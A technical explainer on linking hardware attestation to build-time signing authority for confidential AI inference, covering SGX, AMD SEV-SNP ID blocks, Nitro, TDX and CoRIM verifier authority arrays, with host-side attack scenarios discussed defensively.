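# Linking Runtime Attestation to Build-Time Signing Authority in Confidential Computing for AI Models

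## What attestation proves and what a signature proves

Confidential computing runs software so that the machine's owner cannot read or change the data the software is processing. It depends on remote attestation, in which the processor produces a signed statement of the code it has loaded, and a remote party checks that statement before sending the machine anything valuable. In a separate and older practice, software makers sign the files they release so that users can tell who made them. Linking the two would let the remote party learn both which code is running and who vouches for it. Some of the standards for linking them are still drafts.

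Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarize patient records. An AI developer owns the model, and a cloud company owns the servers on which it runs. The patient records and the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its behavior) both end up in the memory of the cloud company's servers. Ordinary encryption protects them on disk and on the network, but the processor has to work on unencrypted data, and while it does, anyone with enough privilege on an ordinary server can copy them.

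### Three parties who do not trust each other

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) calls the three parties the data owner, the model owner and the service provider. The data owner, here the hospital, fears that the other two will read or keep its records. The model owner fears that somebody will copy the weights. The service provider wants both as customers, so it has to show them that it cannot see the records or the weights. For design purposes, each party treats the other two as attackers.

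The data owner's fear is well founded. Over several months in 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that each prompt contained fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so any attempt to use a key showed which prompt an outsider had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, dropped three of them. It also withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

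The model owner faces the most risk when the customer owns the machine. NVIDIA has announced that customers in government, health care and finance can run Google's Gemini models in their own data centers, on NVIDIA Blackwell chips with confidential computing. The customer then owns the data and also hosts Google's weights.

### From hash to attestation report

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one byte of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. A hash therefore identifies a file exactly, but it contains no information about where the file came from.

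A digital signature supplies the missing evidence of origin. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed these exact bytes. A public key is only a number, so the checker also needs a reason to connect it with a name. A certificate is a signed statement that makes this connection. Its signer may have a certificate from someone else, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the checker has already chosen to trust.

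A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change. Intel SGX protects an enclave, which is a program or part of one. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine (a confidential VM), including its operating system. This suits AI work because a model server needs drivers and many libraries, but all of that extra software is also open to attack.

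A host could claim to use a TEE without using one. Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, points out that a customer who distrusts the host has no reason to believe this claim. The hardware therefore supplies the proof. As code and configuration load, the processor measures them by computing a cryptographic hash. For a confidential VM, the measurement of the initial memory is called the launch digest. The processor puts the measurement in an attestation report and signs the report with a hardware-protected key, which a certificate chain links to the chip's maker.

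The report usually has room for a little data from the program inside the TEE. The program can use this space to bind a fresh public key to the report, along with a random number that the client chose. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The hospital checks the report and encrypts its records to the public key, so only the program inside the TEE can open them.

### Who checks what

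The vocabulary for these exchanges comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a formal standard. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define roles, and one organization can fill several of them:

- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, such as an attestation report.
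- The verifier checks that evidence against expected values and a policy, and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on the result, for example by sending data.
- The endorser, typically the chip's maker, vouches that the attester can measure and sign honestly.
- The reference value provider publishes the reference values, meaning the measurements that the verifier should expect.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends it to the verifier and then shows the result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The hospital's case has two relying parties, because the developer also wants proof before it lets the machine decrypt the weights (key release).

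A product that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched in September 2026 illustrates the attestation roles. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes the attester, a confidential VM on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP joined to NVIDIA GPUs in their own confidential mode. The verifier is Intel's Trust Authority service, which compares the machine at boot with registered values for the configuration that Cohere, Intel and NVIDIA approved. The relying party is the customer, who Cohere says receives an attestation report with every inference.

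So the customer can learn that the machine matches what Cohere approved. For a customer worried about Cohere itself, how useful that is depends on whether anyone else has examined the software. Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack so that auditors can examine it.

None of this protects anyone unless the relying party refuses to deal with a machine that fails attestation. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that an attestation has no effect on security if it ends up in a log nobody reads. One of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack.

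### The gap between the running code and the signed file

Suppose the hospital has a valid attestation report from a genuine AMD processor and a server image file with the developer's valid signature. The report, which contains a 384-bit launch digest, establishes what is running, and the signature establishes who vouches for the file. Neither establishes that the running code came from that file, so a dishonest host could keep the signed image on its disk and boot something else.

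Hashing the file and comparing the result with the attestation report does not generally work, because the two hashes cover different bytes. According to *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), an SGX measurement covers the contents, relative position and security flags of each memory page. A signature on a downloadable package does not cover that layout. Someone has to calculate in advance the measurement the file will produce when it loads, and sign that value.

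SGX makes this step part of starting an enclave. The builder signs a small certificate that contains the expected measurement and the builder's public key. The processor checks the signature, compares the expected measurement with the one it has just taken, and stops if they differ. It then records two identities. The MRENCLAVE register holds the measurement, and the MRSIGNER register holds a hash of the builder's public key, which Anati and colleagues describe as the identity of "an authority over the enclave". The attestation includes both.

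The processor takes the public key from the enclave's certificate and does not check whose key it is. Anyone can alter an enclave, sign it with a new key and start it. MRSIGNER will then contain the hash of the new key, so the verifier has to check that the hash is the one it expects. Confidential VMs need an equivalent signing mechanism. AMD uses the ID block, a signed structure that the processor checks at launch. CoRIM, a draft internet standard, instead gives the verifier signed reference values.

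Even a perfect link between a measurement and its signer does not establish the quality of the code. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, another provider of TEE-based inference, by exploiting a flaw in the model-serving software inside the TEE. According to Miller, the TEE worked as intended, but the code it was protecting was vulnerable. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only if it links to something like an audit.

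The value of a signature also depends on who signs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that if the model owner builds the enclave program, the data owner cannot rule out a hidden function that reveals its data, and that if the service provider builds it, the model owner has the same doubt about the weights. A signature from the model owner may therefore fully satisfy the model owner but give a data owner, such as a hospital, very little assurance.

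### Pinning a hash or pinning a signer

A relying party has two basic ways to decide which machines to accept. With hash pinning, it accepts any machine whose measurement is on a list it has approved. With signer pinning, it keeps a public key and accepts any measurement that the key's holder has signed. Amazon supports both for Nitro Enclaves, its own form of TEE. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a value called PCR0 is a hash of the enclave image, while PCR8 is a measurement of the certificate that signed it. A policy based on PCR8 keeps working when the image changes.

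That convenience matters a lot because every new release has a new hash. Large services also replace their machines gradually, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends adding the new reference value before deployment begins, accepting both values during the rollout, and then removing the old one, or the new one if the rollout fails. Skipping the overlap risks downtime because machines still waiting for the upgrade will fail verification. Outside customers who keep their own lists must all make the same change in time. Signer pinning requires none of this, but certificates expire, and an Amazon enclave will not start if its signing certificate is no longer valid.

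A relying party that pins the signer approves programs that do not exist yet. An insider, a thief with a copy of the key, or a developer under a court order can sign a version that copies out the data, and that version will pass the relying party's check.

Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, stores a master key on its nodes' disks. Each node seals the master key by encrypting it under a key that the processor derives for a particular enclave or signer. A participant in the project's forum recalls in *Tradeoffs Discussion* that the plan before launch was to seal to the exact code hash. The team abandoned that plan because a mistake in passing the master key to a new version could permanently disable the network. It sealed to the signer instead, so any program the developers signed could open the master key. The developers could have signed a program that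 printed the key and run it offline on their own machine without leaving a trace. In March 2023, researchers whose abstract appeared with the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) reported that the upgrade process had inadvertently created a decryption backdoor.

The network later switched to sealing against the enclave's exact hash. Under *Secret Network v 1.18*, the old enclave has to export the master key to an approved successor. Because a faulty successor could now halt the network, the developers added an emergency procedure in which validators (the operators who run the network) with 66 percent of the voting power, or 11 of 25 on a fixed list, can sign the hash of a repaired version. According to *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing*, the developers' signature was still necessary.

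Old releases are a risk under either rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts a retired enclave with a known flaw to obtain the decrypted weights. The attack works by default under signer pinning, because the old signature is still valid, but under hash pinning it works only if someone forgot to delete the old hash. The usual remedy is a security version number, which the enclave's author raises after each fix. Microsoft lets customers write a policy that fails attestation if the number differs from the one the author recommends. This protects against an honest signer's old mistakes, but not against a rogue signer, who can choose any number.

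A policy can also combine these rules, as in an example from Intel that requires both a given code hash and a given signer. The signer check matters even though the hash already fixes the code, because an attacker can re-sign an unchanged enclave. Other enclaves that the attacker signs on that machine can then unseal anything the re-signed enclave seals to its signer.

Hash pinning is only as trustworthy as the source of the hashes. A hospital that copies each new hash from the developer's website is trusting the developer about as much as if it had pinned the developer's key, although it can notice each change. The stricter rule helps most when the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, has examined the build behind the hash. For the developer, who holds the signing key and wants only to keep the weights from the host, signer pinning with a version number is often a reasonable tradeoff.

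Tracing the hospital's running model back to people it has reason to trust takes several links, each of which has to connect to the next:

- hardware: the attestation report comes from a genuine chip whose key has not leaked;
- launch measurement: the report contains the measurement of the software that actually started;
- build signer: an identifiable party signed that same measurement and can answer for how the software came about;
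- weights: the model that the software loads is the intended one, which the launch measurement may not show, because one generic server program can load many different models;
- training: those weights came out of the data and the process that their owner describes.

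## How processors record who signed a confidential machine's image

AMD's SEV-SNP processors can check a signature on a confidential VM's image before the VM starts and put a hash of the signer's public key into every attestation report. The hospital would then have both the launch digest and a way to recognize whoever signed it in one report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (revision 1.57, January 2025) defines the procedure. AMD has since added fields to the attestation report.

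The hypervisor and the security processor carry out the launch. The hypervisor is the cloud company's program for creating and running virtual machines. The security processor is a separate core on the AMD chip that runs only firmware signed by AMD. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) assumes that the cloud company may alter the image or choose an insecure configuration, and trusts it only to keep the virtual machine available. The security processor must therefore check, or at least record, everything the hypervisor supplies.

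### Calculating the launch digest

The hypervisor first sends the security processor a guest policy, eight bytes of settings that stay fixed for the life of the VM. One setting controls whether the hypervisor may use debugging commands, which can decrypt the VM's memory. Another controls whether the VM may move to a different machine. The security processor stores the policy and sets the launch digest to zero.

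The hypervisor then hands over the VM's initial memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. For each page, the security processor updates the launch digest (LD):

LD := Hash(LD || page || metadata)

The two bars mean the items are joined end to end. Powell notes that the formula is slightly simplified. In full, the security processor fills in a 112-byte record with the old digest, the SHA-384 hash of the page, and the page's type, permissions and address in the VM's memory. The SHA-384 hash of this record becomes the new digest.

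Each digest depends on the one before it, so the final value depends on every page and their order. A hypervisor that changes one byte, moves a page to another address or swaps two pages will get a different result. It has no practical way to restore the expected value by adding pages. The hypervisor may hand over memory in 2-megabyte blocks, but the security processor measures each block as 512 small pages, so the block size doesn't affect the digest.

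The measurement includes only the type and address of some pages, not their contents. The hypervisor can add "unmeasured" pages, whose contents the security processor encrypts but does not hash, so the VM's software must treat them as untrusted input. The hypervisor also supplies a page describing the processor's features, which the firmware checks for insecure values instead of hashing.

The initial image is unencrypted when it reaches the machine, so AMD advised in a 2020 white paper against putting secrets in it. The image can also be small. Edgeless Systems' product Contrast runs containers (packaged applications) inside confidential VMs. According to the company's *The manifest*, written for Contrast version 1.21, the launch digest covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small startup file system and the kernel's command line. It also indirectly covers the main file system, because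 the command line contains that file system's hash.

The developer can calculate the digest in advance with virtee's open-source tool *sev-snp-measure*. The tool needs the files and the number and model of the virtual processors, because the processors' starting register values are part of the measured memory. The same image therefore has different digests on machines with four and eight virtual processors. Contrast can derive the expected digests for machines with up to 220 virtual processors.

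Even a host upgrade can change the digest. Linux 6.6 made more SEV-SNP features available and turned some on by default, so the tool's default feature setting changed from 0x1 to 0x21. A relying party that pins hashes may need many for a single release. If it pins the signer instead, it needs only one key digest, but the developer must sign a separate ID block for each expected launch digest.

### Checking the ID block

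When all the pages are in place, the hypervisor asks the security processor to finish the launch. The request can include an ID block, a 96-byte structure that the developer prepared beforehand. The ID block contains the expected launch digest, the required policy, a security version number, and labels for the product family and the image. A second structure contains the ID block's signature and the ID key, the public key used to check it. This structure may also contain an author key, a second public key whose owner has signed the ID key.

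The security processor goes through the following steps:

1. It compares the launch digest in the ID block with the one it has calculated.
2. It compares the policy in the ID block with the one the hypervisor sent at the start.
3. It checks the signature on the ID block against the ID key.
4. If there is an author key, it checks the author key's signature on the ID key.

If any step fails, the security processor returns an error and the VM cannot run. If all the steps succeed, the processor stores the SHA-384 hash of the ID key and puts it in the ID_KEY_DIGEST field of every later attestation report. The hash of an author key goes in AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST. The report also contains the launch digest, the policy, the version number and the two labels, and the chip signs all of it with its own key.

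The developer never has to put its private key on the cloud company's machines. The developer signs the ID block in its own offices and sends it with the image, and the cloud company can use both as often as it likes.

### Two keys and a version number

According to Powell, the author key is meant to make key management easier. A developer can keep the author key in a safe place and use it only to certify the ID keys that sign releases, perhaps a different one for each product. A developer who has to replace an ID key certifies the new one with the same author key, so relying parties that pin the author key do not have to change anything.

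The author key also preserves a VM's access to stored data when the ID key is replaced. A VM can request a key derived from the chip's secret and use it to seal data on disk. The security processor always mixes the author key into this derived key, or the ID key if there is no author key. Without an author key, replacing the ID key would change the derived key and lock the VM out of its data.

An author key's signature on an ID key covers only the public key and has no expiry date, and the security processor has no list of revoked keys. The signature on a stolen ID key therefore stays valid indefinitely. A verifier that pins the author key also needs a list of ID keys to reject. It can check ID keys against this list because the attestation report contains digests of both keys.

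The security version number lets a verifier reject old releases, as it does for SGX enclaves. If version 5 of the developer's server fixes a serious flaw, the cloud company can still launch version 4 with its old ID block. But the attestation report will contain the number 4, which the cloud company cannot raise without invalidating the signature, so a verifier that requires at least 5 will reject the machine.

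The version number can also protect sealed data. A VM can have the security processor mix a version number into its derived key, as long as that number is no higher than the one in its ID block. Version 5 can therefore obtain the key that version 4 used and read the old data, but version 4 cannot obtain version 5's key. This protection works only if the developer wrote the software to request it.

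### What the key digests prove

A recognized ID_KEY_DIGEST in a genuine attestation report proves that the holder of the matching private key signed this launch digest and this policy, and that the security processor compared both with the actual VM. This closes the gap between the running code and the signed file, because the signature covers the measured memory itself. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), an individual internet draft of 16 July, would let a verifier list the key digests as the authority for the measurement.

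The digest does not reveal who holds the key. An ID block has no room for a certificate, and the security processor accepts any correctly formatted key. The hospital has to learn from another source, such as a contract or the developer's website, that a particular 48-byte digest belongs to the developer.

The signature also does not prove that the key holder built the image or looked at it. The virtee tool creates an ID block from a launch digest and the private key files and does not need the image, so an employee could sign a digest that arrived by email. Whether a signature means somebody reviewed the code depends entirely on the signer's procedures.

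The signature also does not cover some of the configuration. When the launch finishes, the hypervisor can supply 32 bytes called HOST_DATA, which the security processor copies into the attestation report without interpreting them. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, for version 1.15, describes storing the hash of a configuration document in this field. The document lists the containers that the VM may run. Software inside the VM hashes the document and stops if the result does not match HOST_DATA. The verifier separately checks that the hash is on its approved list.

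The ID block does not include HOST_DATA, so two VMs with the same ID_KEY_DIGEST can be running different containers. If the developer ships its model server as a container, the hospital learns nothing about the model server from the ID key, so it also has to check the configuration hash.

### Why the verifier has to know the key

The hypervisor supplies the ID block, which AMD makes optional. If the cloud company alters the image and omits the ID block, the VM still starts normally, with an ID_KEY_DIGEST of all zeros. If the cloud company instead signs a new ID block for the altered image with its own key, the VM also starts, and the field contains the hash of that key. In both cases, the chip signs the attestation report and the report is accurate.

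A host that signs its own ID block can also choose the other fields, so it could copy the developer's product labels and set the highest possible version number. The labels and version number are therefore meaningful only after the verifier has recognized the signing key.

A verifier that relies on the signer must therefore reject zeros and any digest that is not on its list. For the owner of a VM, Powell phrases this check as "Is this you?" pkg.go.dev's *idkeydigest* documents a software package that performs the check. The package's strict setting returns an error if the digest is not among the accepted values. A looser setting passes unfamiliar digests to Microsoft's Azure Attestation service, so the user also relies on Microsoft's judgment.

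Checking ID_KEY_DIGEST alone is not enough, because anyone can sign somebody else's public key. The cloud company could launch the developer's genuine image with its genuine ID block but add its own author key. Every check would succeed, but the VM's derived keys would depend on the cloud company's author key. The cloud company could then start a malicious VM on the same chip under the same author key, derive the same keys, and read the data the genuine VM had sealed.

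This attack follows from AMD's rules for deriving keys. It fails if the genuine VM requests a key derived partly from its own measurement, because the malicious VM has a different measurement. A verifier can also block the attack by rejecting any unexpected author key, including one that appears where there should be none.

Another exception arises when a VM moves to a new machine with the help of a migration agent, which is itself a confidential VM. The agent gives the new machine's security processor the VM's saved state, including its launch digest and key digests. The import procedure in AMD's specification does not repeat the signature check, so a dishonest agent could supply false digests. The VM's attestation report identifies the agent, and AMD advises verifiers to check the agent's own report as well.

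### Signing without a signer

For Contrast, Edgeless Systems wanted the security processor to check the launch digest and policy, which requires an ID block with a valid signature. But if the company signed with its own key, customers would have to trust it not to sign anything else. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes an unusual solution called anonymous ID block signing, in which the signature is valid but nobody has the private key.

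The method relies on the mathematics of ECDSA, the only signature scheme that AMD supports here. ECDSA works with points on a curve, which can be added or multiplied by a whole number. Everyone uses the same starting point, G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Computing Q from d is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to compute d from Q.

To sign a message whose hash is z, the signer picks a secret random number k and calculates the point R = kG. The signature consists of two numbers. The first, r, is the x-coordinate of R, and the second is s = k⁻¹(z + rd). These calculations use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. A valid signature satisfies this equation:

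sR = zG + rQ

Anyone who knows the message, the signature and the point R can rearrange the equation to find the public key:

Q = r⁻¹(sR − zG)

Normally the private key comes first and the signature last. Contrast reverses the order. It fixes the signature at (r, s) = (2, 1) for every release, takes R as a point with x-coordinate 2, and hashes the ID block to get z. The public key is then:

Q = 2⁻¹(R − zG)

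Two mirror-image points on the curve have the x-coordinate 2, so there are two possible public keys. Contrast uses the key with the smaller x-coordinate. The security processor then checks the signature as usual and finds it valid, because zG + 2Q equals R.

The private key for Q would be 2⁻¹(k − z), where k is the number that produces R when multiplied by G. Nobody picked that k, and finding it from R is the problem whose difficulty makes ECDSA secure. The choice of small constants matters because Edgeless Systems could have calculated the private key for every release if it had picked k first and published the resulting r. An r obtained that way would look like a random 384-bit number, with a negligible chance of being 2.

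Every ID block produces a different public key, so ID_KEY_DIGEST now works as a hash of the image and policy. It adds no information because the attestation report already contains every variable field of the ID block. A verifier can rebuild the block, calculate the public key, and confirm that its hash matches. A relying party that pins this digest is doing hash pinning and has to update the pinned value for each new release.

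A verifier should not accept a digest merely because it is non-zero. A host could use anonymous signing to give a malicious image a valid signature and a non-zero digest that don't correspond to any signer.

The ID key changes with every release, so the keys that a VM derives from the chip change too. For secrets that must survive an upgrade, Contrast uses its Coordinator, a central program that runs in its own confidential VM. The Coordinator derives these secrets from a stored seed, and they stay the same when the customer updates the deployment.

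Customers still have to trust Edgeless Systems to some extent. They check the Coordinator with a command-line tool that has the expected measurements built in, and the company acknowledges in its documentation that this tool is effectively the root of trust. Anyone who could replace the tool could also replace the measurements. Anonymous signing does remove a long-lived key that someone could use to approve new images without customers noticing.

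Contrast does use ordinary signing keys to authorize changes to its manifest, a file listing the measurements and configurations that the Coordinator accepts. The customer can name these keys. If the customer names none, nobody can update the deployment.

### Signer fields on other hardware

Other processors and cloud platforms have comparable fields, but they differ in whether anything checks a signature before filling them in.

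| Platform | Field | Contents | Signature check at launch | If nobody has signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | ID_KEY_DIGEST and AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST | Hashes of the public keys | Yes, if the host supplies an ID block | The VM starts and the fields are zero |
| Intel SGX | MRSIGNER | Hash of the builder's public key | Always | The enclave does not start |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | PCR8 | Measurement of the signing certificate | Yes, for signed images | The enclave starts, but PCR8 identifies no signer |
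| Intel TDX | MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG | Values entered by the host | None | The fields contain whatever the host entered |

SGX is the strictest because it requires every enclave to be signed, but a verifier still has to recognize the signing key. Nitro's PCR8 depends on the whole certificate, so it changes when a developer renews an expiring certificate, even if the key stays the same. Relying parties then have to update their policies.

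TDX has no equivalent of the ID block. The hypervisor enters the owner fields when it creates the VM, and the processor copies them into the attestation report. A dishonest cloud company could start an altered image and enter the hash of the developer's public key as MROWNER, so a matching MROWNER is not evidence that the developer signed the image. To get the digest of the developer's key into an AMD report this way, the company would need the developer's private key to sign the altered image's launch digest.

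Fields that the host fills in can still be useful if the verifier already knows what they should contain. On TDX, Contrast puts its configuration hash in a third such field, MRCONFIGID, and checks it the same way it checks HOST_DATA on AMD. If the host enters a different hash, the VM fails verification. For evidence of who signed a TDX image, the verifier needs a separately signed list of expected measurements.

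## How a verifier's authority array joins a measurement to a signer

A verifier may have to check both AMD machines, whose attestation reports can contain the digest of a signing key, and Intel TDX machines, whose reports contain no reliable evidence of a signer. For both, it needs to record which keys are the authority for which measurements. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM), a draft internet standard by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), describes one way to do this for both kinds of machine. It defines a format for manifests, which are signed files of reference values and endorsements, and explains how a verifier can process them while keeping an authority array beside each claim about a machine.

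Draft 11 of CoRIM came out on 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. A verifier may store its records in another form, but the draft recommends this procedure for every verifier that uses CoRIM files.

### Entries in the appraisal claims set

The verifier writes down what it learns about a machine in the appraisal claims set, which is a list of entries. Each machine has its own list. CoRIM's term for an entry is an environment-claim tuple, and an entry about a measurement has these fields:

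- environment: the part of the machine that the claims are about, which a class, instance or group identifier names;
- element-list: the measured elements, each with its claims, such as a digest or a security version number;
- authority: the keys of whoever made the claims (the authority array);
- cmtype: whether the claims came from evidence, a reference value or an endorsement;
- profile: an optional pointer to extra rules for a particular kind of hardware.

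The authority array can hold public keys, certificates, or digests of either. It usually contains one item, the key that signed the attestation report or the manifest. In an entry that comes straight from an attestation report, this is the chip's key, because the chip is the source of the claim. The developer's key appears in an authority array only if the verifier adds another entry.

The verifier merges two entries only if they have the same environment, type, authority and profile. If two companies confirm the same launch digest, the claims set will therefore contain a separate entry for each company rather than one entry with both keys.

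### Match and augment

The verifier first discards any manifest that has expired, has an invalid signature, or comes from an unauthorized source. A signed manifest needs a certificate chain leading to one of the verifier's trust anchors, which are the root keys it already accepts.

After checking the attestation report, the verifier puts its claims directly into the claims set under the attester's key. It converts the statements in the manifests into items, most of which have one or more conditions and an addition, and puts them in a staging area. It then runs a procedure that Birkholz and colleagues call "match and augment":

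```
for each item in the staging area:
    if every condition of the item matches some entry in the claims set:
        if the addition passes the consistency checks:
            append the addition to the claims set
```

The verifier checks a reference value only against evidence entries. If the expected measurement matches, the verifier adds a copy of the claim under the manifest signer's key; otherwise it adds nothing. A manifest could list a launch digest for each machine size, and a running VM would normally match only one of them.

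The copy contains the value from the evidence, not the manifest. The two can differ because a manifest may give a range, such as a security version number of at least 5. If the machine reports 7, the copy will contain 7.

An endorsement adds a claim that the machine did not make about itself. Its conditions can match evidence, reference values or other endorsements. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a signed endorsement stating that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The verifier would add the owner's name under the signer's key.

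Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a device from a fictional manufacturer, Acme. Acme's manifest lists two acceptable firmware digests. A certifier's manifest gives a certification number to devices with one of those digests. When a device reports the certified digest, the verifier ends up with three entries: the digest under the device's key, a copy of it under Acme's key, and the certification number under the certifier's key. Acme's other digest does not match, so the verifier adds no entry for it.

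The order of the items matters because what one item adds may satisfy another item's condition. The procedure assumes that the verifier has sorted the items so that each comes after any it depends on. When no items are left, the verifier passes the claims set to a policy engine, which applies the relying party's or verifier owner's rules and produces the result.

### The matching rule for authority arrays

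A condition can include a list of keys. It matches an entry's authority array if every key in the condition appears, byte for byte, in the array. The order of the keys makes no difference. If C is the set of keys in the condition and E is the set in the entry, the rule is:

C ⊆ E

Adding keys to a condition therefore makes it stricter. The condition {A, B} requires both A and B to be in the array, so a relying party that would accept either key has to write two alternative rules. The verifier ignores any other keys in the array, so a condition cannot require that A be the only key. A condition with no authority field accepts an entry under any key.

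The comparison uses encoded bytes, including a tag number that identifies the type of item that follows. A full public key therefore does not match a digest of the same key. Policy writers must use the same encoding as the verifier, or a correct key will fail to match.

The keys, environment and claims in the condition must all match within the same entry. Here too, the verifier ignores anything extra in the entry, so a reference value that names a class of chips but no particular chip can match evidence from any chip in the class.

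### The ID block as a reference value

An AMD processor checks the signature on an ID block when a VM starts, but the verifier receives only an attestation report with the digests of the signing keys. Glaze's AMD profile, a set of rules for using CoRIM with SEV-SNP, has an optional step that turns these digests into an authority array. The verifier itself creates a reference-value entry with the same environment as the evidence and some of the same claims. It sets the entry's authority to the ID key digest, plus the author key digest if there is one.

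For a manifest, the verifier checks the signature and finds a certificate chain to a root it accepts, but for an ID block it has no certificate to examine and relies on the processor's check. The cloud company could use an ID block to get an entry under its own key, so an entry from an ID block is useful only if a later condition names a key that the relying party recognizes.

Glaze also requires the verifier to discard the ID-block entry at the end of the appraisal session, because the environment does not identify the VM. AMD machines can sign attestation reports with a key unique to the chip, or with a key derived from a secret that AMD shares with the cloud provider. The environment can identify the chip in the first case, and it identifies the provider in the second. But many VMs can share a chip, and a provider may run a huge number of them.

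Suppose the verifier appraises the developer's VM, which has security version number 5, and keeps the entry to reuse as a reference value. The cloud company then starts a malicious image on the same chip, using its own ID block with the same version number. Because the chip's identifier and the version number both match, the verifier would add an entry under the developer's keys to the malicious VM's claims set. If the environment named only the provider, this could also happen on a different machine.

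The attestation report contains an identifier for the VM, REPORT_ID. Glaze treats it as a measured value instead of part of the environment's name, on the grounds that it is short-lived and does not identify the security processor that produces the report. An endorsement of one VM can still include REPORT_ID as a condition.

### A claims set with three entries

Suppose the AI developer from the hospital example gets its server image from a software vendor. The developer signs an ID block for the image with its ID key, which its author key has certified. The vendor separately publishes a CoRIM manifest that lists the image's launch digest. When the hospital's verifier appraises the VM, it makes three entries:

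| Entry | Type | Environment | Main claims | Authority array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Evidence | This chip | Launch digest, policy, version number, key digests and the rest of the attestation report | [chip key] |
| ID block | Reference value | This chip | Copies of two fields from the evidence | [ID key, author key] |
| Manifest | Reference value | AMD chips of this class | Launch digest | [vendor key] |

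The hospital can now test conditions against these authority arrays:

| Keys in the condition | Evidence entry | ID-block entry | Manifest entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {ID key} | No | Yes | No | Match |
| {ID key, author key} | No | Yes | No | Match |
| {ID key, vendor key} | No | No | No | No match |

The condition {ID key} succeeds because the verifier ignores the author key in the ID-block entry. The condition {author key} would also succeed, and would still succeed if the developer replaced its ID key.

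The condition {ID key, vendor key} fails even though the developer and the vendor have both approved the image. No single entry contains both keys, and the verifier cannot merge the ID-block and manifest entries because their authority arrays differ. A hospital that wants both approvals needs a policy that requires two separate conditions to succeed, one with {ID key} and the other with {vendor key}.

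Two separate conditions are safe only if every entry in the claims set concerns the same VM. If the verifier mixed evidence from two VMs on one chip, the developer's VM could satisfy one condition and a different VM could satisfy the other. Birkholz and colleagues require a separate claims set for each attester, but with AMD hardware the verifier cannot rely on the environment field to distinguish two VMs, so it must track which attestation report arrived in which session.

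#### Another image under a different key

Now suppose the cloud company changes the image and signs a new ID block with its own key. The VM still starts, but its launch digest has changed. The vendor's reference value no longer matches the digest, so the verifier adds no manifest entry. The claims set contains only the evidence under [chip key] and an ID-block entry under [cloud company's key].

All three conditions in the table fail, and so does {vendor key}. But a condition that required only a security version number of at least 5, and no keys, would succeed, because the cloud company can put any number in its own ID block.

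If the cloud company instead launched the genuine image with its own author key to influence the VM's derived keys, the authority array would be [ID key, cloud company's key]. This array matches the condition {ID key} but not {ID key, author key}, so a relying party that expects an author key should include it in the condition.

If a developer uses no author key, no authority condition can exclude the cloud company's key, because the matching rule ignores extra keys. An ordinary condition on the evidence cannot exclude it either, because such a condition can require a field to be present but not to be absent. The policy engine therefore has to inspect the evidence and reject it if it contains an author key digest.

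### The missing launch digest

A more basic weakness of the ID-block entry is that it does not contain the launch digest. Under Glaze's profile, the verifier copies only elements 0 and 1 from the evidence. In the last numbered version of the profile, from December 2024, element 0 is the version of the attestation report's format, element 1 is the security version number, and the launch digest is element 641.

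The working copy of 16 July 2025 still copies elements 0 and 1, but it now has two numbering schemes. One is in the profile's list of measurements, and the other is in the rules for translating an attestation report into evidence:

| Field in the attestation report | Number in the list of measurements | Number in the translation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 0 | 0 |
| Security version number | 1 | 32 |
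| Policy | 2 | 64 |
| Launch digest | 641 | 1152 |
| HOST_DATA | 642 | 1536 |
| ID key digest | 643 | 1792 |
| Author key digest | 644 | 2176 |

The translation rules number each field by its bit offset in the attestation report. The launch digest starts 144 bytes into the report, so its number is 1152 (144 × 8). Glaze states this convention at the head of the list of measurements, but most of the list does not follow it, so the list is probably left over from the earlier version.

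The mismatch matters because the translation rules determine what the evidence entry contains. Under those rules there is no element 1, so a verifier that followed the instructions for the ID-block entry could copy only the format version, which the developer never signed because the ID block does not include it. Even with the old numbering, the entry would connect the developer's keys only to the format version and the security version number.

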